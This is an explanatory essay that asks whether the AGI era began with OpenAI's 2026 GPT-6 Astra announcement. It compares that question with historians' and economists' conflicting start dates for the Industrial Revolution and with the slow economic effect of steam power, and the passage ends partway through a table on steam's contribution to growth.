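# Whether AGI Has Already Begun, and How the Start of a Technological Revolution Is Dated

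## What does it mean to ask whether AGI has already begun?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at about the human level. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of the AI company OpenAI, announced that the AGI era had arrived, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Not long before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*.

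People who argue about whether AGI has begun disagree partly about what existing systems can do and partly about what counts as AGI. They also face a problem historians know well, which is how to date the start of something that grew gradually.

The question concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Most grew out of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text by predicting the next word. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which means that the user sets a goal and the model uses software to carry out a series of steps towards it. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman was presenting, uses browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers do not have to build a special connection to each program. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal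 contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. The company says it can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and it helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people on unfamiliar problems, but the foundation that runs the benchmark said at the same time that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

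### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. His main subject was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products and copies of themselves. He discussed advanced AI because it could run such production without people, which would let a country multiply its arsenal in days and tempt its rivals to strike first. By AGI he meant systems "that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", as quoted in The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand*. They had to be able to replace human brains in jobs like running a factory or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious.

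The phrase did not spread from there. Around 2002, AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title would annoy other researchers by implying that their AI was not real, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but preferred it to the existing term "strong AI", partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used that term for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to disparage some good programs. He heard about Gubrud's paper only years later.

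The collection appeared as *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), though Goertzel has also given the year as 2005. It used the name for work that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term, to distinguish that work from ordinary AI research.

The name AGI was meant to contrast with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, as the chess computer Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, describes AGI as a rallying word for researchers who thought their field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that made everybody else's work sound frivolous. Some of that narrow work, such as work on games, later helped the field advance. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013),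 in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that a first workshop in 2006 showed him how many researchers had been keeping quiet about their ambitions to build AGI for fear of their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008 and deliberately favored no particular approach to building it.

For its first decade, the term "AGI" mostly referred to an ambition, and people can share an ambition without agreeing on what would count as achieving it. Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general, which makes generality a matter of degree.

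The criteria for having reached AGI came later, and they changed. According to Mitchell, once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI also raised the required level of performance, defining AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The science journalist George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of performance are separate scales that have been confused. He contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares mostly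 about generality, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. Someone who defines AGI as a machine that outperforms most people at most paid work could agree with them about everything the 2023 models could do and still conclude that AGI had not arrived.

### A first system and an era

"AGI has begun" can refer to two different events. One is the appearance of the first system that meets some criterion. Dating it requires stating the criterion and testing systems in the order they appeared until one passes. People may dispute the date, but it could in principle be a single day.

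The other event is the start of a period, the "AGI era" of Brockman's announcement. No test of a single model can show whether a period has started, because that depends on what happens afterward. A system that passed every test but sat unused in a laboratory would not start one. But several systems that each fail some part of the criterion might together change how people work so much that later generations date an era from them.

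Brockman made both kinds of claim in one briefing. He expected people to look back and say that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, and he thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era was under way. Altman had already told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably disagree about the month or even the year.

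Test results bear directly on when the first AGI system appeared, but dating the start of an AGI era also requires knowing who uses the systems and what has changed as a result. A person can therefore consistently accept that some 2026 model meets a definition of AGI and deny that a new era has started.

### Three clocks

Even someone who has decided to date an era will find that the evidence arrives at different times. What a technology can do in its makers' demonstrations, how widely people use it, and how much it affects what statisticians measure all change at different speeds. We can think of these as an ability clock, a use clock and an effect clock.

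The age of the car could reasonably be said to have begun in 1886, around 1910 or in the 1920s, depending on whether we date it by ability, use or effect. Karl Benz patented a three-wheeled vehicle with a petrol engine in Mannheim in 1886, and two years later his wife, Bertha, showed that it worked outside the workshop by driving one to Pforzheim, roughly 100 kilometres away. Wide use came much later. The United States had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and more than nine million in 1920. The number of horses on American farms began its long decline only in the second half of the 1910s, as cars, lorries and tractors took over their work. A New Yorker in 1895 could therefore have argued that the age of the car had begun, or that it hadn't, without getting any facts wrong.

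Altman's own working day illustrates the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises an August 2026 interview in which he said that, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected rapid upheaval in the software industry. He now thought he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, since purchasing, company procedures and personal habits change more slowly than the technology. Although he has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at hand, he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list as he has for twenty years.

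This is one man's anecdote, but he has every reason to describe uptake as fast. The cause of the delay is less clear. Habit may be part of it. Altman also blamed the products, which have access to too little of a user's context and don't yet have a form as natural as the iPhone was for phones. A third possibility is that demonstrations make the systems look more capable than they are. Fried cautioned at Astra's launch that nobody yet knew how well it would handle such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. If it turned out to handle them badly, the apparent delay could be explained by people dating the ability too early rather than being slow to use it.

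### The usual comparison, and the grey zone

The precedent people nearly always cite for AGI is the Industrial Revolution, the change from hand production to powered machinery that began in Britain. Textbooks date it to about 1760 to 1840. It is the best-known case of new technology changing how almost everyone in a society worked and lived. Forecasters use "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

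There is also a more technical reason. Steam power was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are other examples, and AI is a strong candidate. The three clocks tend to diverge for such technologies because every trade has to work out for itself how to use them. A cotton mill and a railway, for example, need different things from a steam engine.

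The comparison is imperfect in at least one way that affects dating. Nobody in 1760 was expecting an industrial revolution or raising money from investors by promising one. Companies together worth more than $1 trillion now say they are racing towards AGI (Fortune, 2026), so they may announce it before it arrives, or even if it never does. The textbook dates are also less certain than they seem, and scholars' proposed start dates are more than two centuries apart.

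A spread like that need not mean that most of the scholars are wrong. The start of the day also depends on the definition used. For astronomers, night ends when the sun is still 18 degrees below the horizon, because the sky is already too bright for the faintest stars. Navigators use 12 degrees, roughly when the horizon at sea becomes visible. Civil dawn comes at 6 degrees, when there is roughly enough light to work outdoors, and most people would say the day starts at sunrise. When the sun is 10 degrees below the horizon, an astronomer has already stopped observing and a builder cannot yet start work. They agree about where the sun is but define the start of the day differently, so a more precise measurement would not settle their disagreement.

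That interval is a grey zone, a period when a change has begun by some reasonable criteria but not by others. Outside the grey zone, the criteria agree. In London in December, for example, every sensible criterion for daytime excludes midnight and includes noon.

The dispute over AGI may be of this kind, but it also involves factual uncertainty. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. Testers can check that prediction, but testing cannot settle whether failing at such things would disqualify Astra, because that depends on the criterion for AGI.

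### What depends on a date

The start of AGI has a grey zone, as dawn does. People can't simply leave it vague, because several things depend on whether AGI has begun, and they need different degrees of precision.

A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 is neither true nor false until someone specifies its resolution criteria, the conditions that settle whether it has come true. Two forecasters who use different criteria can name different years and both be right.

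Contracts need an even more precise definition of AGI, because payments can depend on it. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger. By September 2026 it no longer was, and Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in remarks reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler reasonably concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. It is much easier for a company to declare that AGI has begun when no contract clause depends on the declaration.

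Safety commitments don't have to refer to AGI. OpenAI's preparedness framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI classified Astra as critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It had already slowed the release to add safety testing, and it kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. None of this required deciding whether Astra was AGI. The definition does matter for laws that refer to AGI. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible", and the choice among them could change which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what those systems do.

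The term AGI also carries public expectations, which require no precision and may be the most consequential. According to Musser, the term has steered trillions of dollars of investment and fed fears that machines will displace people. Fortune reported that some computer scientists avoid it because they think it can never be defined or measured. Others suspect that companies like it because it is easy to claim progress towards a vague milestone. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, Altman said there "isn't any" significance. Walsh agreed that the term was irrelevant marketing but added that it mattered more to OpenAI, which is valued at more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

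## When did the Industrial Revolution begin, and why do the answers differ by two centuries?

The textbook dates for the Industrial Revolution, about 1760 to 1840, go back to lectures that Arnold Toynbee gave at Oxford in 1880 and 1881. For about half a century hardly anyone challenged his starting date. Some historians have since moved it to the 1540s and others to the 1780s, and economists using data on incomes, wages and occupations have proposed dates around 1600, 1660 and 1820.

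Deane (1965) surveyed the dispute in *The First Industrial Revolution* and concluded that it came down to "differences of emphasis rather than substance". In her view, historians agreed about what had happened in Britain, but some preferred to stress continuity while others looked for turning points. That was a fair description in 1965 but is less true now, because later research has led to disagreements about the facts, including how much food British farms produced and how fast productivity grew.

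### Competition, coal and exports

Toynbee wrote in *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England* that before 1760 "none of the great mechanical inventions had been introduced". But he located the essence of the revolution in "the substitution of competition for the medieval regulations" that had governed how people produced and shared wealth. Machines were one part of the change he described, and another was enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms. Enclosure covered a few hundred thousand acres in the fifty years before 1760 and nearly seven million in the eighty-odd years after it.

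Some of Toynbee's evidence, such as his population figures, shows no particular change in 1760. By his figures, the population of England never grew by more than 3% in a decade before 1751. It then grew by 6% in each of the next three decades, and the rate climbed to 18% between 1811 and 1821. He seems to have chosen 1760 largely so that he could describe the old England before following its transformation.

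The American historian John Nef attacked this framework in 1934. He focused on large-scale industry that needed a lot of capital, and traced it to the mines and coal-burning works of 1540 to 1640. In his account, industrialism rose over more than three hundred years, from the middle of the sixteenth century to the end of the nineteenth. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Nef (1943) complained that there was "scarcely a conception in economic history more misleading" than the idea that events in England between 1760 and 1832 explained modern civilisation.

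Nef (1977) described how a shortage of wood sent the price of firewood and timber soaring under Elizabeth I and James I, which pushed Britain towards coal earlier than its neighbours. He wrote that the adoption of coal led to the Industrial Revolution. That leaves his dating open to question, because we could count the switch to coal as the revolution's first stage or only as one of its causes, and the choice moves the starting date by some two centuries.

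The 1780s became the conventional date because of trade statistics. Customs and shipping records are the fullest figures for the whole eighteenth century, so, as Deane explained, economic historians relied largely on movements in foreign trade to date the revolution. Imports, exports and shipping all rose steeply after a slump in 1781. T. S. Ashton calculated that more than half of the century's growth in coal shipments, and nine-tenths of its growth in cotton exports, came in its last eighteen years. The German economist Walther Hoffmann looked for the point at which industrial output first grew by more than 2% a year, and found it around 1780.

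W. W. Rostow argued that Britain went through a "take-off into sustained growth" between 1783 and 1802, after which growth became automatic and irreversible. Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian who disagreed with Rostow about most other things, also dated the start of the revolution to the 1780s, when, in his view, human societies first became able to multiply their output without any visible limit.

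There are reasons to be careful with this date. The American War had caused the slump of 1781, and any series looks steeper when measured from a wartime low. Foreign trade was also only part of the economy, and cotton, the most spectacular export, grew from almost nothing. Rostow himself later extended the take-off to 1830 and described the years up to 1802 as only an "initial surge".

### A smaller acceleration, and the case against the name

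In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated Britain's growth after 1760 and got much lower figures than earlier estimates, partly because they gave less weight to cotton, whose exceptional growth had raised the older averages. The difference is largest for total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour, capital and land used. Charles Feinstein had estimated that it grew by 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 1.3% a year from 1801 to 1830. Crafts and Harley's figures imply about 0.1% and 0.35%.

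The revision also changed what people believed about earlier centuries. Historians have a reasonably good idea of how rich Britain was by the middle of the nineteenth century. If it grew more slowly over the previous hundred years than they had thought, it must have been richer at the start, and so must have grown earlier. Crafts and Harley's lower estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution therefore gave economists a reason to look for growth before it.

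Some historians have concluded that the term "Industrial Revolution" should be dropped. John Clapham and Herbert Heaton, leading figures in the field in the 1930s and 1940s, avoided it long before the new estimates. Jonathan Hughes remarked in 1970 that it is hard to think of a change that took seventy years, from 1760 to 1830, as abrupt. In the early 1980s Rondo Cameron called the term a misnomer.

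One argument for this view is that the change was confined to a few industries, while most people carried on working much as before. Pereira (2010) tested this by looking for structural breaks in the output of individual British industries. A structural break is a point at which the average growth or behaviour of a data series changes. Growth accelerated in most of these industries, not only in cotton and iron.

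The objection that the change was too slow to be a revolution is harder to test, because nobody has defined how fast a revolution must be. Hardy (2016), in *The making of Industrial Britain*, points out that humans spent hundreds of thousands of years as hunter-gatherers and then about ten thousand as settled farmers. On that scale, even a shift that took a few centuries might count as a revolution. Hughes and Hardy could agree on every growth rate in the literature and still disagree about whether to call the change one.

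### Income per head since 1270

Broadberry, Campbell, Klein and colleagues extended the search back to the Middle Ages in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). They estimated the annual output of farms, industry and services, for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain afterwards, and divided the total by the population. On average, income per head grew by about 0.2% a year in the five centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Few people would have noticed such slow growth in their lifetime, but over five centuries it more than doubled incomes.

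Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted a series of straight-line trends to the same estimates and found that income per head grew by only 0.03% a year before 1663. At that rate, it would take more than two thousand years to double. Much of the medieval gain came in a single jump after the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, rather than through steady growth from 1270. The plague left fewer people to share the land, and income per survivor settled about 36% higher, but the underlying rate of growth did not change.

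Trend growth in income per head rose to 0.84% a year after 1663, fell to 0.27% after 1707, and reached 1.03% only after 1822. At 1.03% a year, incomes double in less than seventy years. Income per head therefore gives at least two plausible starting dates, 1663 and 1822, and the classic years of the Industrial Revolution fall in the relatively slow period from 1707 to 1822.

When Crafts and Mills turned from income per head to total output, the break moved to 1781. Growth in total output rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year, and growth in industrial output rose from 0.67% to 2.66%, with a break in the same year. These results come from the same reconstruction of the economy as the dates of 1663 and 1822. The dates differ because population grew very fast after 1780, so for forty years much of the extra output went to feeding and clothing extra people. Rostow and Hobsbawm were right about the 1780s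 if the question is when Britain began to produce much more, but the corresponding change in the average person's income came a generation or two later.

These dates are less precise than they look. Crafts and Mills chose the breaks in income per head by eye, guided by the account in the 2015 book, because the available automatic methods did not suit their model. The economists Greasley, Madsen and Wohar had earlier allowed two breaks in the same estimates, extended to 2011, and got 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills dismissed that analysis as superficial, but it shows how much the dates depend on the assumptions and data used. They also tried a smoothing method that assumes no breaks. Its margins of error were so wide that, by the usual statistical standard, growth could not be distinguished from zero even in the nineteenth century.

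In *Dating the Great Divergence*, Goldstone (2021) rejects the idea that modern growth began in the seventeenth century. He notes that nearly all the growth in English income per head between the 1270s and the 1750s came in two half-centuries, 1350 to 1400 and 1650 to 1700, when the population was falling. Without the growth in those two periods, income per head in 1750 would have been about 12% higher than in 1270 instead of 135% higher. Goldstone counts growth as modern only if income per head keeps rising while the population also rises, and he finds no such pattern before about 1800.

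He compares the English spurt with Holland's Golden Age. Income per head in Holland rose by about 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, but two centuries later it was only 4.4% higher than in the 1590s. The Dutch case shows that a burst of growth doesn't necessarily mark the start of a new era. People describe the 1660s as a beginning only because English growth didn't stop in the same way.

One of Goldstone's supporting arguments is weaker. He calculates that if the English population had kept growing by 0.6% a year after 1650, the gains in income per head would have almost disappeared. But he adds the extra people without adding anything they would have produced.

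Goldstone also disputes the figures. In the 2015 reconstruction, farm output per head rose by about 5% between 1750 and 1800, but three other sets of estimates show a fall of 25% to 35%. The reconstruction implies that Britain produced 84 pounds of meat per person a year in the first decade of the nineteenth century, slightly more than the beef and pork that people in China ate in 2018. Goldstone finds this implausible, especially since army and prison records suggest that British people born late in the eighteenth century grew up shorter than those born earlier. If farm output per head fell by 25%, income per head grew by only 0.20% a year in the second half of the eighteenth century, rather than 0.39%. Better farm records could settle this dispute, but eighteenth-century farm accounts rarely include the number of animals.

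### Productivity, worked out from the plague

Reconstructing medieval output means estimating harvests, herds and the work of countless small workshops. There are better records of wages and population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to work out English productivity between 1250 and 1870 without needing an output series. The three economists had first circulated the study as a working paper in 2021, and its simplest version rests on one equation:

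w = φ − αl + a

Here w is the real wage, or what a day's pay could buy, l is the amount of labour, and a is productivity. Labour is assumed to be proportional to the population. All three variables are logarithms, so equal steps represent equal percentage changes. The constant φ accounts for the fixed quantity of land and the units of measurement.

The remaining term, α, measures how far wages fall when the population grows. When more people work the same land, they have to farm poorer soil or work each acre harder, so an additional worker adds less to the harvest and employers will pay less.

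To estimate α, the economists needed a large change in population that was unrelated to wages or productivity, so they used the Black Death. They compared wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because landlords had tried to hold pay down, helped by a 1351 law that capped wages at their pre-plague level. The comparison gave an α of 0.70, which means that halving the population raises real wages by about 62% even if productivity stays the same.

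The argument for zero growth uses two dates, 1300 and 1630. Between them, plague cut the English population by half and wages rose a great deal. Then the population recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Writing the equation for each date and subtracting one from the other gives:

a(1630) − a(1300) = [w(1630) − w(1300)] + α[l(1630) − l(1300)] ≈ 0

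Both brackets are close to zero, so the change in productivity must be too. This holds for any value of α, as long as it stayed the same. If productivity had risen over those three centuries, England in 1630 should have been able to support the same number of people at higher wages, or more people at the same wages. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which in this equation can only result from higher productivity.

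Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2% per decade until 1800, and by about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth of 2% per decade is slow, but over two centuries it raises productivity by almost half.

The date of 1600 is a best estimate with a wide margin of error. The economists allowed one break between 1550 and 1800 and calculated how probable each decade was. In the simple version, the probability is highest at 1600 and stays high for the next two decades, but there is only a 60% chance that the break came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680. In the fuller versions, 1600 is also the most likely date. A break in 1600 is compatible with the economy of 1630 still looking like that of 1300, because three decades of growth at 2% per decade would have raised productivity by only about 6%.

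The date matters because it bears on what caused growth. According to one influential theory, growth began because the Glorious Revolution of 1688 gave Parliament power over the Crown and so made property more secure. If growth began around 1600, the Glorious Revolution cannot have started it but may have helped to keep it going. The simple version gives about a one in four chance that the break came in 1680 or later, so its evidence against the theory is good but not decisive.

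The second break has a different status. The economists did not find the date of 1810 in the data. They put a break there in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimated only how much growth changed. The answer depends heavily on what they assumed about land:

| Version of the model | Growth per decade, about 1600 to 1800 | Growth per decade after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
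| Capital added, importance of land constant | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, importance of land falling after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

The first two versions show a dramatic break in 1810. In the third, which the economists prefer, the change is much more modest. The population of England rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land had still limited production as much as it did in the Middle Ages, that increase alone would have cut wages by more than half. Wages rose instead, so a model with a constant α implies an enormous rise in productivity to offset the population growth. If land was becoming less important, population growth lowered wages less, and a smaller rise in productivity is enough to explain the wage increase.

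It is realistic to assume that land became less important, because coal replaced sources of energy that depended on it. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimates that in 1560 nearly nine-tenths of the energy used in England and Wales came from working animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land for food, fodder or trees. By 1850 coal supplied more than nine-tenths. In the model, this shift counts as a change in the structure of production, so it isn't included in productivity growth.

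But freeing the economy from its dependence on land is a large part of what many people mean by the Industrial Revolution, so the 5% figure doesn't show that the revolution was minor. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether to call the change productivity growth or structural change depends on "how detailed a model one considers". In all three versions, productivity starts to grow around 1600. Depending on the version, 1810 looks like either a second, much larger beginning or a further step on the same path.

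Other assumptions matter less. Some historians think people worked many more days a year after 1600. Allowing for that raises the two growth rates to 3% and 6% but does not change the starting date. The largest conflict is with the economic historian Gregory Clark, whose estimates show English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Part of the gap came from a mistake in Clark's 2010 figures, a spurious drop between 1540 and 1550 that he later corrected. The rest comes from different data and ways of combining them.

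### What men did for a living

Another way to date industrialisation is to count the people who worked in industry, which a Cambridge project led by Leigh Shaw-Taylor has been doing for more than twenty years. The project's main source for 1600 to 1800 is a collection of more than two million wills and probate inventories, which often give the dead person's occupation, according to the University of Cambridge's 2024 announcement *‘Nation of makers’*. Poll tax returns, baptism registers and censuses cover other periods.

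Shaw-Taylor, in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, reports the share of working men in the secondary sector, which includes manufacturing, construction and utilities. Village blacksmiths and weavers working at home both count. The share was about 17% in 1381, 30% in 1601 and 43% in 1701, then hardly changed for two hundred years. The shift from farming to making things was therefore over before 1750, though generations of scholars had placed it between 1750 and 1850. In France, the share was only 16% at the start of the eighteenth century.

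The national share of men working in industry stayed flat after 1700, but industry shifted a great deal between regions. Norfolk was probably the most industrial county in England in 1700, with 63% of its men in industry, but the share fell to 39% during the eighteenth century as many men went back to farm work. In Lancashire, which had coal, the share rose from 42% in 1660 to 61% in 1750. People in the two counties might therefore have disagreed about whether the country was industrialising.

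*The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion about the timing, but it uses some of the Cambridge work, so it is not fully independent. It also shows how much estimation such figures involve. The military surveys of 1522 list about a quarter of the men only as "labourers", so the researchers had to allocate them statistically to farming, industry or services. Many people also had more than one occupation, though this may matter less than expected, because farmers who wove cloth and weavers who farmed partly cancel out.

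Critics of the early date usually reply that a country of hand-weavers is not an industrial society. Shaw-Taylor largely accepts the distinction and calls the period from about 1550 to 1700 labour-intensive industrialisation. A weaver with a hand loom could make only a limited amount of cloth, so manufacturing could become a larger part of the economy only if a larger share of men worked in it. From the late eighteenth century, water-powered and then steam-powered mills let each worker produce far more, so output could rise sharply while the share of men in industry stayed the same. The Cambridge figures can therefore be flat after 1700 even though the growth of industrial output roughly quadrupled after 1781.

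It is hard to say where hand industry ended and machine industry began. Hardy notes that nineteenth-century historians of the hosiery trade traced the industry back to William Lee, who invented a frame for knitting stockings in 1589. Lee's frame was a machine, but a person powered it. If the source of power is the test, water-driven mills come before steam-driven ones, and steam took decades longer to affect national productivity.

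Wrigley regards energy as the crucial change, but dating it raises the same difficulty. He places the economy's switch from plants and muscle to minerals in the late eighteenth century, as steam power advanced. Yet he estimates that coal already supplied about half of all energy in England and Wales by 1700. People then burned it almost entirely for heat, and the steam engine later made it possible to turn that heat into motion. Nef's date fits the spread of coal as a fuel, and Wrigley's fits its use to drive machinery.

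The occupational series covers only men, which is its most serious gap. Hand spinning was mostly women's work, and it was among the first jobs that the mills took over. The Cambridge researchers think that between 60% and 80% of adult women were in the labour force in 1760, but only 43% in 1851. If that is roughly right, the period in which the male figures barely change was one of upheaval for women. The project has yet to produce a series for both sexes, which might give a noticeably different picture of the eighteenth century.

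### Which disagreements are about facts?

One way to sort these disputes is to ask which would remain if we had a complete record of every wage, harvest and occupation in Britain since 1270. The record would settle the disagreement between Goldstone and the 2015 reconstruction over farm output, bring Clark and Bouscasse much closer on productivity, and show how many days people worked. These factual disagreements matter because, depending on the answers, income per head either grew at a respectable pace in the late eighteenth century or barely grew at all.

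Nef and Rostow would still disagree if they accepted the same facts, and so would people who count a nation of cottage weavers as industrialised and people who think industrialisation requires mills. Goldstone would still deny that modern growth began in the 1660s even if he lost the argument about meat, because his main objection is that the growth was not sustained while the population grew. Most of the gap between the 1540s and the 1780s comes from such disagreements over definitions, so Deane's verdict has held up well for this gap, the widest one.

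The size of the break in 1810 depends partly on evidence and partly on definitions. A complete record would show how much coal people burned and what they paid for land, but an economist would still have to decide whether escaping the limits of land counts as higher productivity.

Each date below is defensible by its own criterion, and each leaves out something that another historian considers essential.

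| Criterion | Series or evidence | Date | What the date leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any long-run rise in income per head | Output reconstruction in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* | From 1270 | Almost all the growth before 1750 came in two spurts |
| Large-scale industry and the switch from wood to coal | Nef's history of fuel and industry | 1540 to 1640 | Powered machinery and the later acceleration in output |
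| Men moving from farming into making things | Shaw-Taylor's occupational records | About 1550 to 1700 | Women's work, and output per worker |
| First lasting growth in productivity | Wages and population, in the model of Bouscasse and colleagues | About 1600 | How slow the growth was, and the effect of coal after 1760 |
| First clear rise in the growth of income per head | Trends fitted by Crafts and Mills | 1663 | The slowdown after 1707 |
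| Competition in place of medieval regulation | Toynbee's account of trade, farming and population | 1760 | Industry that had grown up before then |
| Faster growth in total and industrial output | Trade figures for Rostow, output trends for Crafts and Mills | 1780s | Income per head, which was still growing slowly |
| Coal replacing muscle as a source of motion | Wrigley's energy estimates | Late 18th century | The large amounts of coal already burned for heat |
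| Income per head rising along with population | Goldstone's reading of the output reconstruction | About 1800 | Decades of inventions and new factories |
| Income per head growing at a modern rate | Trends fitted by Crafts and Mills | 1822 | Nearly everything that people picture when they hear the name |

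## How long after the start could earlier technological revolutions be recognised?

Historians set all their dates for the Industrial Revolution in hindsight. Toynbee lectured on it 120 years after the date he gave for its start. People living through such a change have much less information, and with steam, electricity and computing, they took decades to find clear evidence of an economic effect.

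### What the classical economists saw

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, seven years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo wrote over the next half-century. All three became known for explaining how economies grow, and they lived in the first country to industrialise. Yet Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that they were unaware of the transformation and all dismissed the possibility of one. He adds that a man in the street in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution, but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through a more important one.

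The economists had good reason to expect growth to stop. Production takes labour, capital and land, and the supply of land is fixed. As an economy grew, it needed more farmland for food, more pasture for wool and more woodland for the charcoal used to make iron, all from the same limited area. Each extra worker and each extra pound of capital would therefore add less output, until growth stopped. Earlier bursts of growth, such as Holland's, had faded, which fitted the theory.

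Coal undermined the argument that a fixed supply of land limits growth, because it supplies heat without taking up fields or forest. Wrigley's figures, in a column for VoxEU, imply that coal already provided nearly four-fifths of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the nineteenth century. Ricardo published his version of the argument in 1817, when most London fireplaces already burned coal. But he had little chance to observe fast growth in income per head, which Crafts and Mills date from 1822, because he died in 1823.

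People did notice changes at the time. Between 1811 and 1816 the textile workers known as Luddites broke machines that they blamed for ruining their trades, and in 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles*, conceding that machines could harm workers. But people had no reason to expect growth to last. Wrigley thinks historians should worry less about how growth sped up than about why it didn't end. If lasting growth defines an industrial revolution, nobody could have confirmed that one was under way until growth had outlasted the earlier spurts.

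The term "industrial revolution" was also slow to come into use. Louis-Guillaume Otto, a French diplomat, used it in 1799, but about France. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui applied it to Britain in 1837, as did Friedrich Engels in 1845, and it became standard in English only after Toynbee's lectures. Wrigley says Karl Marx's generation was the first to fully appreciate what had happened. That recognition came about eighty years after the revolution began if it is dated from 1760, or closer to sixty if it is dated from the 1780s.

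### Steam, which took about eighty years to matter

Better statistics would not have helped Ricardo much, at least with steam. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added each year to the growth of output per worker in Britain, counting two effects. The first is that workers had more steam power to work with, which he measured by multiplying the growth in steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. The second is that steam power became cheaper, which he measured by the resources this saved as a share of the whole economy.

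The first calculation explains most of the delay. Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but engines accounted for only about 0.1% of national income, so they added roughly 0.004 percentage points a year to growth. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew slightly more slowly, by 3.9% a year, but engines accounted for 2.2% of national income and contributed about twenty times as much to growth. A new technology can therefore grow quickly for decades without noticeably raising national growth if it remains a small part of the economy.

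From 1830 Crafts added railways, which ran on steam:

| Period | Stationary engines (percentage points a year) | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

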